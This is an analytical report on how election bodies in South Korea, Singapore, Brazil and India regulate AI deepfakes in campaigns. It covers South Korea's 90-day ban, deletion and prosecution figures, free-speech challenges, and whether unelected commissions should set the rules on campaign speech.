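An election commission that enforces a statute has powers that an advisory can't give it, such as reporting any offender for prosecution and making platforms delete posts. But it has to apply whatever rule parliament chose. South Korea's National Election Commission enforces a ban on realistic AI campaign material in the 90 days before a vote. In each of the last two elections, it asked platforms to delete more than 10,000 posts, while police sent only a few people to prosecutors.

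### From a labelling standard to a ban

The commission set its own rule on AI before parliament did. Early in 2022 it announced that campaigns could use deepfakes if they labelled them and avoided falsehood and slander, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. It was responding to avatars such as "AI Yoon Suk Yeol", a digital version of the People Power Party's presidential candidate that gave cheeky answers to questions.

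The standard proved too weak that June. Some of the party's local election candidates used a Yoon avatar in fake videos in which he, by then president, appeared to endorse them. The commission could do little because the election law contained no penalty, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). India's commission is in a similar position with its advisories.

In November 2023, members of a committee of South Korea's National Assembly first leaned towards allowing labelled AI material in campaigns, partly because it could cut costs. Jang Dong-hyeok, who now leads the People Power Party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse, and the committee moved towards a ban. It compromised on a ban in the 90 days before an election and labels the rest of the time, as Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee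 of Political Reform Special Committee* reported. Members took the 90 days from an existing rule that stops lawmakers publishing reports on their own work before a general election.

The Assembly passed the amendment on 20 December 2023, and it took effect on 29 January 2024. Lawmakers needed less than two months once they began, but they began more than a year after the fake endorsements. The ban started 72 days before the April 2024 general election, so it did not cover the full 90 days the first time it applied.

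### What the ban covers

Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act applies to AI-made sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality. For 90 days before an election, nobody may make, edit, share, show or post such material to campaign. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $6,800 to $34,000). The ban applies even if the content is true, the person shown agreed to it or it carries a label.

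Outside the 90 days, AI campaign material is legal if it carries a label that meets the commission's rules. But a label does not excuse a false claim about a candidate, and omitting the label increases the punishment for such a claim.

*정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), a casebook for campaigners, explains how the commission reads the law. A video can fall under the law even if a careful viewer, or one who knows about deepfakes, could tell that it is fake. Text is exempt, and so is a photo retouched by hand in editing software, but not one retouched with the software's AI features. A cartoon that speaks in a candidate's real voice may break the law if viewers could mistake the situation for a real one. Campaigns also had to delete properly labelled AI posts because the 90-day period before the 2026 local elections began on 5 March.

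South Korea's ban is wider than Brazil's in one respect, because it covers a realistic AI-generated street scene even if nobody recognisable appears in it.

The ban also applies to ordinary voters. In April 2025, when AI-made profile pictures were popular, the commission warned that posting an AI image of a favourite candidate with words of support could be a crime, 한국법률일보 reported.

Sitting lawmakers keep one advantage, because the casebook lets them use deepfakes in reports on their own work during the 90 days, as long as they don't use them to campaign and they follow the other rules on such reports. A challenger has no such report to publish, and a supporter who makes the same video about the lawmaker breaks the ban.

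### How the commission finds and removes posts

In December 2025 the commission set up a 440-member team to deal with false information and defamation. The team uses Aegis, a detection program built by the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. A commission official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly rely on the program because they cannot identify many fakes by eye. The official added that material shared in closed group chats on apps such as KakaoTalk is hard to find.

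The commission's power to have posts removed is older than the ban. Article 82-4 of the same Act lets the commission ask a website or platform to delete anything that breaks election law, and the operator must comply "without delay", according to the translation in Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Public Official Election Act*. The operator and the person who posted the material each have three days to object. The commission calls this a request, but it is much closer to an order than the requests that the British and Philippine commissions send.

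The table gives the published counts for the three national votes since the ban took effect.

| Election | Deepfake deletion requests | Commission's other actions | Police action over deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, general | 388 | 1 warning and 2 requests to comply, by the eve of the vote | No indictments by the 2025 campaign |
| June 2025, presidential | 10,510 | Complaints against 3 people in May | 26 people investigated, 3 sent to prosecutors |
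| June 2026, local | 10,319 a week before the vote | 32 warnings, 2 criminal complaints and 1 request for an investigation by 20 May | 87 people investigated, 26 sent to prosecutors |

*Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* (Korea JoongAng Daily) gives the deletion totals for 2024 and 2025, and *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* (Asia Business Daily) gives the 2026 figure. *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (OECD, 2025) covers the commission's 2025 complaints. The police totals come from *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026). The police totals for 2026 are close to final because the six-month limit on prosecuting most election offences expired on 3 December.

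Enforcement grew quickly. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the commission found 129 deepfakes in the first 19 days of the ban, in early 2024, or about seven a day. In the last full week of May 2026, the commission was requesting more than 200 deletions a day. Better detection and more staff probably explain some of the rise, so the counts do not measure how much faster deepfakes spread. The threat of seven years in prison did not stop thousands of people from posting them.

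Platforms seem to comply with the requests eventually. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports figures from a lawmaker, Jeong Heeyong, on illegal posts of every kind in the elections from 2022 to 2025. The categories listed add up to at least 235,000 posts, so with around 10,000 still up, roughly 96% were gone. By comparison, TikTok removed about 27% of what the authorities flagged to it in Romania's 2025 election.

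The counts do not show how long posts stayed up, which matters more during a campaign. On 13 May 2026 someone posted an AI image of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, a candidate in a parliamentary by-election, carrying shopping through a market. Thousands of people saw it before it emerged that it was fake. Cho's campaign denied making it.

### Why so many deletions led to so few prosecutions

The commission could reasonably call these figures a success. Deleting a post stops it from misleading anyone else, while a trial usually ends after the vote. Prosecuting 10,000 people, many of them presumably fans or hobbyists, would be impractical and harsh. Instead, the commission reserves warnings and complaints for intentional or malicious cases. In February 2026 it filed a complaint against Park Seong-jin, who was seeking a district mayor's post in Ulsan, over an AI-made news video claiming that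 TIME magazine had endorsed him. He withdrew two weeks later, more than three months before the vote.

Police sent 30% of the deepfake suspects to prosecutors in 2026, nearly the same rate as for all election offences (32%), which also suggests that investigators were not pursuing hopeless cases.

But the same figures may mean that the law forbids too much, if officials judged that 10,000 posts broke a criminal law and that almost none of the people responsible deserved punishment. The commission does not have to show that a post deceived anyone or was meant to. One official told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often object when the commission acts against posts that fans made only to show support. Politicians have also argued that policing such posts one by one is unrealistic.

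The penalties explain part of the gap. Within the 90 days, the lightest fine in the law is 10 million won, so the commission has few options between deleting a post and starting a criminal case. Outside that period, it can impose smaller fines itself. In December 2025, a local branch fined two people 5 million won each, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). Those fines were probably for missing labels, since only a court can punish a breach of the ban.

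A random sample of the deleted posts would help show whether the commission succeeded or overreached. If most of them showed a rival saying things he or she never said, the commission was doing what parliament intended. If most were flattering pictures of a favourite candidate, it was mainly removing lawful opinions in an unlawful format. Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of the 2024 deepfakes they reviewed had no deceptive intent, which is a reason to expect that many of the deleted posts were harmless.

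Some of the most serious allegations still reached investigators too late. On 9 June 2026, six days after the local elections, police searched the South Gyeongsang provincial government offices and other sites over an alleged deepfake video from the governor-elect's campaign and alleged interference by officials (정, 2026, *'딥페이크 영상·관권선거 의혹' 경남도청 등 압수수색*).

### The free-speech case against the ban

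Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban in October 2025. In *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), the group argues that parliament banned a technique instead of a harm. The ban can cover satire, a reconstruction of a real event that nobody filmed, illustrations of a candidate's promises, or better weather in the background. It also stops people who fear retaliation from campaigning through a virtual persona. The group points out that knowingly false claims about candidates were already illegal, and that the commission had said the law against such claims could apply to deepfakes.

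The false-claims law is slower to use, however, because officials must first establish what is true. Under the ban, they need to decide only whether AI made the material, whether it looks real and whether it is campaigning. That speed is useful against a fake confession released two days before a vote, but it is a poor reason to ban a labelled speech that the candidate approved. Open Net's case therefore seems strongest for labelled material made with consent.

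The Constitutional Court has rejected restrictions on online election speech. In 2011 it held that a ban on distributing campaign documents could not extend to internet posts, and in 2021 it struck down a rule requiring news sites to verify the real names of people who posted about candidates. Open Net quotes the court's view that in political expression "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception". The deepfake ban was still in force for the June 2026 elections.

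A Supreme Court case shows how badly a deletion request can go wrong. On 13 April 2020, two days before a general election, the commission's Daejeon branch told the operator of an online women's community to delete three posts that it said insulted people's sex in connection with the campaign. One criticized a journalist or news outlet for singling out two female candidates with criminal records. Another condemned an unidentified man who had thrown a stone at a party member helping a candidate.

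In *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), the judges unanimously found that none of the posts broke the law, because the insults were not directly about a party or candidate. They ruled in December 2025, more than five and a half years after the election. The case did not involve AI, but the commission uses the same power against deepfakes. The three-day objection period does little to help someone whose lawful post is removed just before a vote.

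The commission's broad discretion over which campaign posts people may see also depends on public trust, which it may find harder to keep after recent allegations unrelated to deepfakes. In November 2026 a Seoul court ordered the arrest of a regional election official accused of hiding and forging a vote count sheet in the June elections, according to The Korea Times' *1 election official arrested in alleged vote count manipulation case* (2026). The court refused warrants for seven other officials. Investigators said 30 local commissions had reported inaccurate turnout while polls were open, though the final tallies were later corrected.

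### Singapore's narrower ban

Singapore's parliament amended its election laws in October 2024. Since January 2025, they have banned online election advertising that realistically but falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something. The ban applies only from the issue of the writ that starts an election until polls close, a period of weeks. It does not cover AI-generated scenery, but it does cover fake depictions of candidates made without AI. It also applies to flattering fakes. The minister responsible, Josephine Teo, said that it "does not matter if the content is favourable or unfavourable", according to The Edge Singapore.

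The returning officer, a public officer who oversees the election, can order people and platforms to remove banned deepfakes or block them for users in Singapore. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore ban on the publication boosting sharing and reposting of deepfake content* lists maximum penalties of a S$1,000 fine and 12 months in prison for an individual, and a S$1 million fine for a platform. Sharing or boosting someone else's deepfake is also an offence.

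Candidates can ask the officer to review a post, but they face a penalty if they falsely declare that it misrepresents them, for example by calling a genuine recording fake. The penalty partly answers the British ministers' objection that officials cannot reliably tell what is real. The officer must still decide quickly, often with little more than the candidate's word.

The law first applied in the general election of May 2025. There appears to be no published count of the orders the returning officer issued, so it is unclear whether the threat of an order deterred fakes or officials rarely used the power. Fairness is also a concern because the prime minister appoints the officer (Hamzah, 2024, *Stricter advertising rules for next general election*). An opposition candidate has to rely on that officer to act against a fake that helps the governing party.

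### What the commissions gained and what they cannot change

The most useful power the South Korean and Singaporean bodies gained is over people outside the parties. India's advisories bind, at most, recognised parties, and the US ban on posing as a rival campaign covers candidates and their agents. In South Korea and Singapore the rules also cover anonymous supporters, hired influencers and the platforms that carry their posts. South Korea's police investigate breaches too, and for the 2026 elections they assigned 2,096 officers to election crime, which no commission could have done by writing to the parties.

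Both laws depend on finding the material, and prosecutors must identify whoever posted it. Someone abroad who uses a false name has little reason to fear a South Korean court, although a deletion request can still limit the damage if the platform cooperates.

The drawback is that the South Korean commission can no longer choose the rule. It wrote the 2022 standard itself and could have revised it with new guidance, for example by no longer requiring labels on obvious satire. Now only the Assembly or the Constitutional Court can change the 90-day period, the minimum fine, or the rule that labels and consent make no difference. The Philippine commission, by contrast, dropped its registration requirement for private supporters two months after adopting it.

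One advantage of fixed rules is that campaigns know in advance what is allowed. South Korean campaigns knew in January 2026 that a realistic AI video would be illegal in May even if it was labelled. In Brazil that year, campaigns advertised for more than two weeks before the electoral court settled what counted as a deepfake. Fixed rules also prevent a commission from relaxing restrictions for the governing party alone.

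But even with a statute, the commission still has to decide what is "difficult to distinguish" from reality, and it could read those words more narrowly, as Brazil's court did with its own ban. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that standards would become clearer as cases and court rulings accumulate over several elections. Three people were sent to prosecutors in 2025 and 26 in 2026, so that may take a long time. The Assembly could speed this up by letting the commission write exceptions to the ban, as it already lets the commission decide what a label must contain.

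## Should unelected bodies set the rules for campaign speech?

Election commissions can reasonably write the detailed rules on campaign speech, but an elected legislature should set the limits of those rules. Several commissions have acted on AI under very loose limits or none. How much that matters depends on who appoints the commissioners and how easily anyone can overturn their decisions.

### The case for commissions

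Legislators have a personal stake in campaign rules. South Korea's lawmakers, for example, exempted reports on their own work from the country's 90-day ban on deepfakes. Commissioners do not stand for election, so they have less to gain from a rule that favours incumbents.

Legislators may also prefer not to write a rule. On 1 June 2026 Brazil's Social Communication Council, which advises Congress, held a hearing on that year's election, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). Diogo Rais, a law professor and former electoral judge, told the council that Congress had passed about two election laws per election since 1997 but had amended the rules on online campaigning only twice since 2009. Both amendments came in 2017, and one left the rules to the electoral court. Another witness, Débora Salles of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, said that when Congress was debating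 a bill to regulate platforms, the companies used their own services to influence the debate, which may help explain why Congress has changed these rules so rarely. Judges and commissioners are less exposed to such pressure.

A second argument is that commissions know how elections work, but their expertise is in dates, ballots and candidate lists, and AI is new to them too. In *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management* (2024), International IDEA told election bodies to plan their response while the technology was still largely unregulated and little researched. Fernández Gibaja (2025), in *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework*, quotes Tom Rogers, Australia's former electoral commissioner, telling his peers, "Now, we're being forced to become experts on AI." Expertise is therefore a stronger reason to give commissions power over false claims about the vote itself than to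 let them judge whether a video treats a candidate unfairly.

Commissions can also revise their rules for each election. Maria Paula Almada of Aláfia Lab, a Brazilian research group, told the hearing that the electoral court usually notices a problem in one election and writes a rule for the next. In 2024 the problem was edited clips, and the court addressed them in its 2026 rules. This process is quicker than Congress, but the rules still come one election after the problem appears.

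Frequent revision also has drawbacks. According to Rais, Brazil has never held two elections under the same rules. Bruno Hoffmann, president of Camp, an association of political marketing professionals, suggested that the court stress-test its draft rules with people who run campaigns. He expected clearer wording to reduce the lawsuits that overload the regional courts.

### The case against

Leaver (2026) writes in *Elections in the Age of Information Laws*, a report for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), which advises election bodies around the world, that few of these bodies have an explicit mandate to regulate speech. Some have inferred one from their general duty to run free and fair elections. She argues that an unclear mandate is a risk because a commission may come under pressure to go beyond its usual role. International IDEA's *Navigating European Union's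 Digital Regulatory Framework* also calls for clearer mandates for the EU and its member states.

Unclear powers also make it hard for parties to know what they must do. A survey of AI election rules by IDP, a Brazilian institute, lists the Indian commission's May 2024 letter as "binding guidelines", although the letter specifies no penalty. If specialists can read it that way, a small party without lawyers may too.

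Critics also argue that only a legislature should limit political speech. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may restrict expression only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. A commission's rule may fail the first condition if the commission has only inferred its power to make it. Even if the rule is sensible, no elected official has approved it.

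However, legislatures have written some bad speech laws. Leaver counts more than 105 laws against false or harmful information since 2011, and warns that many are vague enough for officials to use selectively against opponents and journalists. Nigeria passed its Cybercrimes Act in 2015 to deal with fraud and digital attacks, but the authorities have since used it to arrest journalists. Zambia's cyber laws of 2025 brought back criminal defamation for online speech. These examples show that a parliamentary vote does not guarantee a narrow rule, but they do not show that legislatures do worse than commissions, because Leaver is describing laws that went wrong.

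A commission's distance from electoral politics does not guarantee that its rules will treat challengers fairly. Rais pointed out that Brazilian parties decide which candidates get broadcast time, so online campaigning is the only kind a candidate can do without the party's approval. He criticised a 2024 rule by the electoral court that, as he read it, bars platforms from recommending political content unless someone has paid to promote it. No statute imposes this restriction. If platforms applied the rule literally, an unknown candidate would have to pay to reach anyone who was not already looking for her, while an incumbent with a large following would lose much less.

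### Does delegation give speed without losing accountability?

Justice Dias Toffoli defended delegation on the ground that it let Brazil's electoral court respond faster than Congress could. He was right about the outcome, since the court adopted AI rules for 2024 and again for 2026, and Congress adopted none. But legislatures can move quickly once they start. South Korea's Assembly passed its deepfake ban less than two months after its members took up the issue. The advantage of delegation in Brazil is that the court has a legal deadline before each election, which forces it to start.

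Toffoli did not address accountability in his argument, as the TSE reported it. Voters cannot remove the court's judges. Congress can in principle override any of the court's rules by statute, but the court adopts them after the constitution's one-year cut-off for Congress has passed, so Congress may have to wait until the next election to correct a rule it dislikes.

Rais told the hearing that the court had a "regulatory superpower". Article 57-J, on online campaigning, does not repeat the limits in Article 105, such as the March deadline and the required public hearing. Rais thinks the court reads Article 57-J separately from the rest of the statute. He said the court had approved some resolutions late, without a hearing, or with rules not found in any statute. He did not name them, but the October 2022 resolution on false claims missed the March deadline.

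By Rais's count, the court's resolutions now contain more than a hundred provisions on the internet, which amount to a digital electoral code that Congress never wrote. He did not blame the judges, who he said were performing a "miracle" with almost no legislation to work from. Without them, he said, Brazil would have had no usable rules. He wanted Congress to set minimum limits and leave the court to update the details.

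Council member Caio Loures asked how Congress could do that without slowing the court down. Rais proposed that a statute define what the court may punish, namely deceptive content that could cause harm. As an electoral judge in São Paulo, he had first asked whether a post harmed or threatened something that electoral law protects, such as equality between candidates. If it did, he then asked whether the post was deceptive.

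This test would still cover a "cheap fake" like the Rahul Gandhi clip, and would probably allow a dubbed speech that the candidate had approved. Judges would disagree about what counts as deceptive, as they have about what counts as a deepfake, but Congress would have drawn the boundary they were interpreting.

### When the same body writes, enforces and judges

According to the TSE, Toffoli told an audience in the Dominican Republic that Brazilian judges can remove fraudulent content and impose penalties without waiting for a complaint. Brazil's electoral courts can therefore write a rule, start a case under it and decide the case.

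This concentration of power has some checks. Rival campaigns bring many of the cases, prosecutors handle criminal charges, and the Supreme Court can review the rules, although the two courts share some members. The electoral court also narrowed its interpretation of its own deepfake ban in September 2026. But a court can more easily reinterpret its own rule than decide that it had no power to write it, so anyone who wants to challenge that power needs a different court.

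Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people can hardly appeal against a decision they are not allowed to read. Leaver cites Irene Khan, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, on the social media guidelines that Brazil's judiciary set after an election. Khan accepted that the guidelines had helped to contain anti-democratic content, but she found that judges had forced the removal of many posts and blocked profiles without waiting for a complaint, sometimes through confidential decisions.

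In the Philippines, the Supreme Court requires a conviction before disqualification, which makes it less likely that the commission will again be both complainant and judge, as it was over the counting-machine videos.

### Who appoints the commissioners?

Separating the roles does little good if the government chooses everyone who fills them. In India, a dispute over how the country picks its election commissioners has reached a five-judge bench of the Supreme Court.

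On 2 March 2023 the Court ruled that the president should appoint the commissioners on the advice of a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice. That December Parliament passed an Act that replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister nominates, giving the government two of the three votes.

Justice Datta (2026), in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India*, quotes the procedure for appointing election commissioners. The law minister and two senior officials draw up a list of five people, but the committee may choose someone else. A vacancy on the committee does not in itself invalidate an appointment, so the government could apparently appoint a commissioner while the opposition leader's seat was empty.

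The petitioners include the Association for Democratic Reforms, which won the 2002 case on candidates' criminal records. They argue that the Act violates the constitution's guarantee of equality and Article 324, on which the commission bases its AI advisories. Two judges heard the case on five days between May and July 2026. The government first defended the Act, then asked the judges to send the case to a larger bench.

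The judges split on that request on 23 September. Datta refused it and gave a provisional view on the Act itself, reasoning that a minister could not be expected to defy the prime minister who had nominated him (Choudhury, *Supreme Court constitutes 5-judge Constitution Bench*). The other judge, Satish Chandra Sharma, disagreed and has since retired. The new bench is due to begin hearing the case on 8 December 2026, according to The Hitavada's *Five-judge SC bench to hear pleas on CEC, EC appointments* (2026). The Court has refused to suspend appointments under the Act in the meantime.

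A ruling against the Act would change how India chooses future commissioners, but it would not add a penalty to the AI advisories. There is no proof that the present commissioners have favoured the government when dealing with campaign AI. But Datta wrote that the commission must be independent and also be seen to act independently, according to The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026).

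Other ways of appointing commissioners also have problems. The balance between parties on the US commission can produce tied votes, and Romania's bureau gave seats first to parties already in parliament. Judges are further from party politics, but in Brazil the replacement of one judge may have determined what counts as a deepfake.

### Why advisories depend more on trust than binding rules do

If a commission fines a party under a published rule, the party can go to court, and a judge can check the decision against the rule. A private warning or a request to a platform usually leaves nothing to challenge, and someone whose post disappears may never learn that a commission asked for its removal. The commission also chooses which fakes to correct in public. When it stays silent, as the Indian commission did over the Maharashtra audio clips, outsiders cannot tell favouritism from caution and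 can only rely on what they already think of the commission.

Soft powers also work only on people who trust the commission. A party that thinks the commissioners are partisan has little reason to follow their advice, and voters who think so are unlikely to accept a correction from them. A fine, by contrast, costs a party the same whether or not it trusts the commission. Khan (2025), in *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age*, cites a 2023 survey in 19 countries in which only just over half of respondents believed that their country's elections had been free and fair. She adds that disinformation aimed at election bodies has become more severe. A commission that relies on advisories therefore depends on public trust that many of its opponents are trying to destroy.

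If a commission without binding powers wants to do more for candidates than Australia's does, it must risk some of its reputation each time it takes a side.

Binding rules also depend on trust, though to a lesser degree. Leaver notes that an accusation of spreading falsehoods can damage someone's reputation long before any legal process begins, particularly if politicians or friendly media repeat it. A commission that opens a case against a candidate a week before the vote may do most of the damage to the candidate's reputation that day, even if a court later clears them.

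### Safeguards and where they exist

Leaver wants any power to order takedowns to come with clear standards, transparency and effective appeals. The table lists five ways to provide these, with the closest existing example of each.

| Safeguard | Closest existing example | Weakness of the example |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that fixes the limits | South Korea and Singapore | The enforcing body cannot relax a rule that proves too broad |
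| A rule that expires | Brazil before 1997, when Congress passed a new law for each election | Campaigns faced new rules every time |
| Public consultation before adoption | Brazil, where the law requires a hearing | The court decides which suggestions to accept |
| Prompt judicial review | Romania in 2025, with 48 hours to go to court | Judges sometimes gave parties under an hour to respond |
| A published log of takedowns | Romania's bureau, which published decisions on online content | Thousands appeared in the last four days, too late for much scrutiny |

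A statute and a commission's rules can work together. South Korea's parliament could define the forbidden content and the maximum penalty, and let the election commission decide matters such as label size and exceptions for satire. This would give the commission the flexibility it now lacks.

An expiry date would make a commission justify its rule again after seeing how it worked. Brazil's AI rules instead stay in force until the judges change them. A rule that expired after one election would suit AI better than most subjects because the technology changes so much between votes. The commission could keep some predictability by adopting the replacement months before the next election, as Brazil's March deadline already requires.

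Consultation improves rules, but it also lets organised interests influence them. Hoffmann told the hearing that his association had proposed the deepfake ban at the court's public hearing in 2024 and that the court had accepted it. He also said that some in his profession feared AI would replace them, so the association had more than one reason to want limits on it. The ban is not wrong for that reason, but the association's role is a reason to publish who asked for what and to seek out groups that stand to lose, such as small campaigns that use AI because they cannot afford a film crew.

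Judges need to hear both sides and still rule in time to restore a post before the vote. Romania's review was quick but did not give both sides a proper hearing, and South Korea's ruling on the three lawful posts came years too late. A fixed period of perhaps two days, with a guaranteed chance to reply, would fit most campaigns. In the last days before a vote, no timetable can give both sides a proper hearing, so the ban on content should be narrow enough that mistakes are unlikely.

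A useful takedown log would list each post, the legal ground for removing it, and the times of the complaint and the removal. India and South Korea publish totals, which don't show whether the commission acted in time or treated both sides alike. The records that platforms file under the EU's Digital Services Act come closer to this standard, because outsiders can use them to estimate delays.

The log should also cover complaints that led to no action. Salles said that her laboratory had published evidence of irregular political advertising in Brazil's 2024 elections and that nothing had happened to the platforms. Almada's project counted 137 cases of AI-generated political content in Brazil between December 2025 and February 2026, before official campaigning began, and only 27% carried a notice of AI use. Outsiders can produce such figures, but only the court can explain why it did not act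 on a particular complaint.
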